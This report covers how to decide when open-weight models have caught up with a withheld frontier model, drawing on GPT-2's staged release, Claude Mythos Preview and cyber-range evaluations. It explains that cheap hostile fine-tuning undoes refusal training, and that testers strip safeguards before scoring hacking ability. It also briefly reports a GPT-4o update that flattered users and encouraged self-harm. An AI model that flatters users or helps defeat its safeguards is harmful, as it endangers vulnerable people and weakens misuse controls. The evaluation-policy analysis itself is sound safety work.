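# How to decide when open-weight AI models have caught up with a withheld model

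## Why a developer would wait for open models to catch up

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests to those computers. A withheld model is one whose developer does not release the weights, and sometimes does not offer general access at all, because of what the model can do.

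A developer that withholds a model's weights has to decide when to stop, and it could promise to release them once freely downloadable models can do the same things. Parity means that openly available models match the withheld model on a stated skill, within a stated margin. A parity rule is a written test, fixed in advance, for deciding whether parity has arrived. No such rule is in general use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should open an advanced model. It notes that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes its own with minimal evaluation. Open models can therefore reach parity regardless of what the cautious company does.

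### What a developer gives up with the weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of openness. It runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications, programming interfaces and downloadable weights, to weights published with training data and code. For a dangerous model, the step that matters is making the weights downloadable, because the developer then loses control of them.

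Until a developer releases a model's weights, it can limit misuse by checking who its customers are, watching their requests for signs of abuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning users who break its terms. It can also withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

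Open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Hugging Face can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. A leak has the same effect as a release. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before opening the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

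Safeguards are also weaker once a model's weights are public. A user who runs the model can leave out any filter that sits outside it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives somewhat more protection, but fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that the best defenses of this kind withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by outside teams, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better in some fields, but it is too late to do this for a finished model, and knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A developer considering whether to open a withheld model should therefore judge it by what it can do without its refusals.

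Open weights still have advantages. Groups that could never pay for a training run can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and study the model for flaws. Anthropic, which has kept its own weights closed, accepts much of this. In a July 2026 statement its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on them. Withholding a model deprives the public of some of these benefits, so a developer needs a reason to keep doing it.

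### The marginal-risk argument

The case for opening at parity rests on marginal risk: the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Let *E* stand for everything people can already get, *m* for the withheld model and *R* for the expected harm to society. The marginal risk of opening *m* is then

*R*(*E* + *m*) − *R*(*E*).

If *E* already contains a downloadable model that gives an attacker the same help as *m*, the difference from adding *m* is close to zero. The harm people can do with *E* may still be very large, but withholding *m* does little to reduce it.

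No one can recall open weights after their release. This is the main reason for caution before the first dangerous model is released, but it also means that *E* will not shrink again once a rival has published one. If another company instead sells the same skill through a hosted service with filters and account checks, attackers cannot use it freely, and the company can still withdraw it. Parity therefore compares the withheld model only with open-weight models.

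The argument needs more than equal skill, however. It has at least five premises, and a test of parity reaches only some of them.

1. A downloadable model can already do the harmful task about as well as the withheld one. A parity test checks this directly.
2. The people who would misuse the withheld model can get hold of the downloadable one and run it. Testers can check part of this by recording what hardware the model needs and what each attempt costs. They cannot find out whether a given criminal group would take the trouble.
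3. The two models stay level after users modify them. Testers can check this if they fine-tune both, which requires the help of the developer that holds the weights.
4. The withheld model is not ahead in some other dangerous skill. A test answers only for the skills it covers. Open models might match a withheld model at writing exploits (working programs that use a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants) and still trail it in work on pathogens.
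5. One more open model of the same strength makes no difference of its own. It does not attract new attackers, for example, and a series of such releases does not add up to a large increase in risk. No test of a model can settle this.

Parity is appealing largely because people can measure the first of these premises. Harm is far harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe the effect of a release on later risk as complex and dependent on context. Testing for parity avoids that estimate because it only requires checking whether two models can do the same things. Anyone who then concludes that releasing the withheld model would do no further harm is relying on the other four premises, usually without evidence.

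Some would reject this argument entirely. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only on credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and they explicitly rule out precedent as a justification. A rival's decision to publish is such a precedent, and it may have been reckless. A defender of the parity argument can reply that withholding a model doesn't reduce risk while an equally capable one is publicly available. That reply is sound if the models really are equal, so the dispute depends on how well anyone has shown that they are.

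A developer could also release a model's weights after a fixed delay or when it ships a successor, and either date would depend on the developer's own schedule. Of the three options, only waiting for open models to catch up requires a test, because the date depends on evidence about other developers' models.

### The precedent of GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and was tiny by present standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the trained model. The company instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November.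 OpenAI called this a staged release and used the months between stages to study misuse with outside partners.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model. Several groups had followed OpenAI's example in withholding larger models. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model. The startup AI21 Labs used an early form of parity reasoning, with parameter count as the test. It published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, on the grounds that this was equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

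After the August release, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, put the weights of a GPT-2 replica online. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. As evidence that the replica matched GPT-2, they reported that the two models had similar perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on most datasets. Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, thought the staged release "a useful experiment".

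When OpenAI published the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it conceded that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report, first published in August and revised in November, explains that staging the release allowed time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

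OpenAI's announcement also included something close to a parity test, though it compared the full model with OpenAI's own earlier releases. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version that was already public scored 6.72, and the 355-million version scored 6.07. OpenAI said the small gain over the public version made it more inclined to release the full model. This is reasoning about marginal risk, but the evidence is weaker because OpenAI judged the difference to be low after seeing the result. Credibility was also only one concern. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, had found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

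The outcome provides little evidence about whether waiting works. OpenAI found little misuse of the smaller versions, but these were weak models, and the company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the organizations given access for defensive security work. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic said it restricted the model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), members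 of Anthropic's security-testing team, wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the restriction was meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available.

A head start of that kind ends when similar models arrive. In June, as it admitted about 150 more organizations, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

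Anthropic did not, however, tie any release of weights to that date. It hoped to widen access to a model on its own servers, and within about two months it had found a way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that the company had launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify. None of this depended on what open models could do. Better safeguards let Anthropic offer a hosted model of this class widely, an option that a developer who wants to publish the weights does not have.

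Anthropic does not appear to have ever promised to open the weights of Mythos Preview. There is no such promise in the April announcement, the June expansion or Amodei's July statement on open weights, in which he repeats that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a critical piece on Techdirt, observed that the company had so far refused to release any open-weight model. The Next Web described gated access as Anthropic's alternative to handing weights over. A parity rule for Mythos Preview is therefore hypothetical, because no one has committed to acting on the result. The model is still a good yardstick because it has a public date and a named dangerous skill, and its developer has said in writing that others will catch up.

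### What a parity rule has to settle

If a developer did make the promise, an enforceable rule would have to specify which models and versions count, and whether testers may remove their safeguards first. It would also have to name the skill being compared. In 2019 a replica could match GPT-2 at predicting text without anyone knowing whether readers found its output as convincing. The rule would have to name the test as well, since AI21 Labs used size, the Brown team used perplexity and OpenAI used a survey. It would have to set the largest shortfall that still counts as a match before the results come in. Finally, it would have to name who decides. The Brown students vouched for their own replica and OpenAI for its own model, and both had already publicly defended how they were releasing their work.

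## Choosing the models, versions and conditions to compare

In spring 2026 some commentators argued that GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, was already as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to people confusing versions of Mythos Preview. Some circulating scores came from an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A parity rule that named only "Mythos Preview" would allow the same confusion.

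### A frozen target or a moving one

A checkpoint is a version of a model's weights saved during training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks, and this one tests whether a model can carry out a long attack unaided. The first checkpoint finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer one finished it in six of ten, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Chance could explain some of the difference between such small samples, but Epoch AI also found the newer checkpoint well ahead across a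 wider set of tests.

An open model that solved The Last Ones three times in ten would therefore have matched the first result and reached only half of the second. If the target keeps moving like this, parity can recede indefinitely. Suppose that the best closed models gain *g* points a month on some test and that open models reach each level *L* months later. If the withheld model starts level with the best closed models and then stays frozen, open models match it after *L* months. If its developer's updates add *u* points a month, the wait *T* satisfies *uT* = *g*(*T* − *L*), which gives

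*T* = *gL* / (*g* − *u*).

If open models lag by six months and the developer keeps improving the withheld model at half the general pace, open models will take a year to catch up instead of six months. If the developer matches the general pace, they will never catch up. Real progress comes in jumps, so this calculation gives only a rough estimate of the delay.

A fixed target is better, because the developer is deciding whether to publish one particular set of weights. Later versions matter only if it means to publish those instead. Anthropic used a fixed target in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. They wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived",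 although Anthropic had since launched the modestly stronger Mythos 5.

If the target is frozen, a developer that wanted to publish soon could nominate an early, weak checkpoint, wait for a quick match and then publish a better one. The rule should therefore require the developer to publish exactly the file that testers compared. The developer can commit to that file by posting its cryptographic hash on the day it announces the restriction. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. For Mythos Preview, the right file would be the April version that partners received, since they never had the early checkpoint.

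Testers should keep only the weights fixed and run old models with the newest tools, because anyone who downloads an old model will use those tools too. The developer therefore has to keep the old checkpoint working and give testers access to it.

### One open model or the best for each skill

Attackers can download as many models as they like, so *E* in the marginal-risk formula includes the best open model for each skill, even if different models are best at different skills.

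Open models with the same general score can differ widely in specific skills. SemiAnalysis reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its general index in August 2026, the same as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into exploits, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for its own GLM-5.3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Kimi K3 a score of 32 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Different testers produced the two ExploitBench figures, but the gap is too wide to ignore, and a rule that picked one open model by its general score could have picked either.

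Two models can also do better together than either does alone. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 tended to succeed on different scenarios in a test of ten simulated break-ins. When the testers took the better result for each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, but the pair had twice the token budget, so the result doesn't show a match on equal terms. The method also suits some skills better than others. An attacker can run two models and see which exploit works, but someone asking two models for scientific advice may be unable to tell which answer is right.

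There is still a case for requiring a single open model to match the withheld model on every test. A long attack needs several skills in sequence, and a model that is good at one step may lose track of what another model did earlier. Two open models could each match the withheld model on half of the short tests, yet together fail at an attack that the withheld model completes alone. The rule can allow for this by using the best open model for each short test and adding at least one long test where open models may work together within a fixed budget.

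Taking the best result from many models also favors lucky ones. If eight equally skilled models each take a noisy test, the top score will usually overstate what any of them can do. Testers should pick the leading model from one set of attempts and then score it on new attempts. When CAISI tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, it similarly chooses the best attack on one set of cases and measures it on another.

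An open model's license terms should not affect whether it is included in the comparison, because a criminal can ignore them. For example, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot's license requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement.

### The date of announcement or the date of download

Companies increasingly announce open-weight models before releasing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI / CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. The weights became public on 27 July, 11 days after the launch, according to Forkast. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The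 company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. The weights appeared on Hugging Face two weeks after the announcement, on 28 August, according to KIberblick.

Measured lag changes little whether it is counted to the announcement or the download date. GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days after Mythos Preview and could be downloaded after 143. The download date is the only safe one to use when deciding whether to open a withheld model. Until then the company can still cancel the release or change the model, as Z.ai said it meant to, so the hosted version tested in the first week may differ from the one people later download. An announcement is useful mainly because it gives testers time to prepare. If they publish early results, they should repeat the main tests on the downloaded files.

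A model may also be hard to run after its release. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Because the model has about 700 billion parameters, a version that fits in that much memory can store only about 2.5 bits per parameter. Such compression, called quantization, can make a model less capable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor at 8 bits per parameter because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had done no serious damage. A parity claim should name the version that testers ran and the hardware it needed.

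### Safeguards, token limits and tools

Elicitation is the work done to make a model show its full ability in a test, using prompts, tools, budgets or further training. A capable model can score badly if testers do this work poorly. Underestimating the open models makes the developer wait longer than it needs to, but the developer may publish something more dangerous than anything already available if testers underestimate the withheld model. The withheld model therefore needs at least as much elicitation effort as the open models.

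AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, acknowledges that its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability". AISI had made no special effort to improve the models' performance. It did not measure how much such effort might have helped, so "slightly" is its judgment.

Safeguards are the most visible difference between the open and withheld models. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and the other closed models with their outer filters switched off. Every model kept the refusals it had learned in training, though attackers who download a model can remove them. Refusals seem to have had little effect on the open models' scores in these tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. If a withheld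 model refuses more often, its score will be too low, which is the more dangerous error, so testers should ask its developer for a version that does not refuse.

Testers also limit the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its short tasks and 100 million for each attempt at a cyber range. It uses the low limit to keep results comparable over the years. In May AISI acknowledged that this limit makes models look weaker than they are, and said recent models gain most from a larger budget. In July it retested the models on the short tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. It reported no such check for the cyber ranges.

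The joint assessment found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, on average, in The Last Ones. An outside critic then objected to the limit of 100 million tokens on the ranges, arguing that Kimi K3 uses unusually many tokens and had probably run out before its progress leveled off. The critic also said that AISI counts text the model has already processed, so its limit is comparable to about 5 million tokens in other tests.

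The way testers count can indeed matter a great deal. A model working as an agent takes one step at a time, and before each step it usually reads the whole history again. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens. After 200 steps the history holds a million tokens, but the model has read

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100.5 million.

If every reading counts in full, this run reaches AISI's limit with only a million tokens of new text. In some of its tests, CAISI counts total input at only 2% of its length, so the same reading would add about 2 million tokens to the count. Counting every reading in full leaves a model that works in many small steps with far less room for new text than one that works in a few large steps.

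The critic's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a run with a higher token limit. A bigger budget might not close the gap, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty in keeping to a long plan. Testers can at least find out whether the limit is the cause by raising it until extra tokens stop helping, and publishing the score at each budget.

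Better prompts and tools can shift scores by more than the gaps between models. A model needs a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, to give it tools and feed the results back. AISI uses a simple one, and CAISI runs most of its agent tests with a standard one. Some models may work better with a different harness, so using the same one for every model may be unfair. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The five models it compared were within four points of one another on each of the three tests, so the wording of the prompt could have changed their order.

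There are fewer measurements of this kind for hacking. Published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 range from 21.4, reported by CAISI, to 24.4, reported by Z.ai. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 rose from 29 to 39 when the model had six hours instead of two, according to KIberblick. These differences are large enough to affect a close comparison, but much smaller than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 in CAISI's ExploitBench test.

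UK AISI / CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted at the time. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models. A parity rule should treat results from a shortened test like this as provisional.

### Further training by anyone who downloads the weights

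Open weights can also be trained further, which can improve a model substantially. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai says all the gains came from further training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, which was announced about two months earlier.

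A test of GLM-5.2 as published could not have shown this potential. But few attackers could repeat what Z.ai did, because it is a large company with its own training systems. The result shows how far a skilled developer can raise a base model's score, but it is weak evidence of what a small criminal group could manage. A rule needs to set how much computing power, data and time testers may spend on training, at a level between no training and what Z.ai did. OpenAI tried a version of this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous skills before releasing it.

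The allowance for work such as fine-tuning should depend on who might misuse the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators describe the assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description covers six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Writing these down helps testers decide whether a week of fine-tuning on rented chips is realistic, and prevents anyone from choosing a more convenient attacker after seeing the scores.

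Evaluators should give the withheld model and the open models the same further training before comparing them, because the withheld model may improve more. If they train only the open models further, they could find a match that disappears once the withheld model is released and attackers start modifying it.

### The price of a match

An open model that does a task for the same price as the withheld model is a close substitute for it. One that costs a hundred times as much can still do the task in principle, but many attackers would not pay that much. A parity claim should therefore state the cost per success for each model.

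AISI published prices with its July comparison, based on each developer's advertised rates. The left-hand figures are for an attempt at a cyber range using the full 100 million tokens. The right-hand figures are averages for short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model and open model | Price of a full range attempt | Price per short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
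| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as its closed counterpart, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 2%, so open models were cheaper wherever they could do the work reliably. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed. Tasks that both models solve every time tend to be easier, and the price advantage may not hold for harder work.

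The range prices are per attempt, successful or not. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying will pay *c*/*p* per success on average. If *p* is zero, no budget is enough. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it six times in ten. At those rates, Kimi K3 would cost the same per success only if each of its attempts cost one-sixth as much, but with ten attempts each, the true rates could be quite different. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 per attempt, a model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would cost $4,600 per success, which a professional criminal group could probably afford. Against a real target, though, repeated failures may alert the defenders, and AISI's ranges impose no penalty for setting off alarms.

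Equal token limits can also favor an expensive model. AISI's full attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85, and for the same money DeepSeek V4-Pro could have used about 7 billion tokens instead of 100 million. V4-Pro fell well short on the ranges, so the extra tokens might not have helped, but a test with equal token limits cannot show whether they would have. Similarly, The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW considered Mythos Preview's precision unprecedented for the number of tokens it used, but that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. GPT-5.5 is closed, so this result doesn't show that open models have caught up, but the same comparison would be worth making with open models. Testers should report results at both equal token budgets and equal cost.

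### A specification to fill in

The form below records these choices. The developer and the testers should complete it before anyone sees a score. They should start with the attacker, because that entry determines the budgets further down. The form does not cover the tests or the largest shortfall that still counts as a match.

| Item | Entry | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Skill: ____ Money: ____ Time: ____ | The most capable attacker the developer's reason for withholding covers |
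| Withheld model | Name: ____ Checkpoint date: ____ File hash: ____ | The version partners had when the developer announced the restriction, and the same file it would publish |
| Skills compared | ____ | Every dangerous skill the developer gave as a reason for withholding |
| Open models | Candidates: ____ Cutoff date: ____ | The best downloadable model for each skill under any license, with teams allowed on long tests |
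| Date that counts | ____ | The first day anyone can download the weights, with tests run on those files |
| Version and hosting | Bits per weight: ____ Hardware: ____ Host: ____ | The version the open model's developer serves, after reproducing some of its published scores |
| Safeguards | Filters: ____ Refusals: ____ | Removed on both sides |
| Running budget | Tokens: ____ Hours: ____ Counting method for repeated text: ____ | Raised until scores level off or the attacker's money runs out |
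| Prompts and tools | Harness for each model: ____ | The best available for each model, with equal effort spent on finding it |
| Further training | Computing power: ____ Data: ____ Weeks: ____ | The same allowance on both sides, within the attacker's means |
| Attempts | Number per task: ____ | Fresh attempts for the leading open model after its selection |
| Price | Highest price per success: ____ Highest ratio to the withheld model: ____ | Results at equal tokens and at equal cost |

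## Using general benchmarks and capability indexes

The form above leaves open which tests decide parity. General benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics, science and programming, are the easiest to use. Developers and independent testers publish results on them for nearly every major model, while far fewer organizations can run dangerous-capability tests.

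A single benchmark is a poor guide. Epoch AI has found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. For its July 2026 assessment, CAISI ran nine benchmarks on both Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.2. On the four that cover graduate-level science and competition mathematics, the models appeared to be at parity, with Mythos Preview averaging 96.3% and GLM-5.2 averaging 95.8%. On the other five, which cover hacking, programming and olympiad science problems, Mythos Preview averaged 75.1% and GLM-5.2 averaged 50.4%.

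A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is, so newer tests can replace older ones once those are saturated and no longer informative.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The research organization Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to the organization's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and members of its safety team helped to write. The method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. If some students took both exams, their results show which was harder, so the examiner can place everyone on one scale. ECI treats the models as students and the benchmarks as exams.

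Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models well near its own difficulty but poorly far above or below it, where they all score near 100% or near zero.

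Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It uses only benchmark scores, not a model's developer, release date or training compute. This produces a range of plausible capability values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval.

The formula depends on *C* and *D* only through their difference, so adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

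Suppose one model is eight points ahead of another, and the weaker one scores 50% on some benchmark. The formula predicts that the stronger model will score 84% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and 65% if it is as shallow as WeirdML. Epoch AI said when it launched the index that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, the length of task a model can complete about half the time. On that basis, a model with an eight-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long.

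Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in Epoch's October 2025 table and 147.3 in its May 2026 table, and the gap between o3 and GPT-5 shrank from about six points to less than three. New data may not explain all of this, since the later table also gives each model one score for all its settings. A parity rule that relies on an index should name a frozen copy of the data and code, because otherwise the withheld model's score could change without anyone retesting the model.

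### Points and months

The gap in points on a given day is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's. The gap in months, or lag, is how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. Each day's lag was the time since the latest date on which the best closed model then available scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model.

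Five rows from its table are enough for an example.

| Model | Weights | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

When Kimi K2.6 came out, it scored 151.60, which was 6.13 points below GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.73. It scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. The last day on which no closed model had a higher score than Kimi K2.6 was therefore 17 November, which makes the lag 154 days, or about five months. The lag would be longer if another closed model had passed 151.60 before Gemini 3 Pro.

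Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap in points jumped to 7.75, while the lag grew only to 157 days. A new closed model widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model arrives. If none had arrived by 28 May, the lag would have been 192 days.

One could also put Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind, because it is roughly level with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Both calculations use the same scores, but the eight-month lag starts at GPT-5's release, while the five-month lag starts on the day a better closed model replaced it.

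Converting between points and months requires a rate of progress. Closed models gained 9.35 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, an eight-point gap equals about seven months, but Epoch's headline lag for early 2026 is four months. Much of the difference arises because Epoch considers an open model caught up once the closed model is not significantly better. When Epoch instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

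In a parity rule, the gap in points shows how far open models are from reaching the withheld model's score, which is fixed because the model is frozen. The lag helps forecast when they will reach it.

### The published estimates

Several groups have estimated the general lag, using different indexes and ways of counting. In addition to Epoch's figures, CAISI has published two, the first in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka published his own calculations in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The team that runs WeirdML also took part in a study of 17 benchmarks.

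| Estimate | Published | Lag | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3.5 months, or 7 points | Best open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | First open and closed models to reach each score |
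| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December | Amazon Ergo and Claude Fable 5 |

Epoch's two estimates do not show that the gap widened. Epoch calculated the first by averaging the time between the open and closed curves over score levels instead of days. Its 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the interval for the gap in points was 0 to 14. The gap also varied a lot within that period. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

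At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, contained no general estimate newer than the four-month figure from May. That figure predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newer entries on the list cover particular skills. Open models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index.

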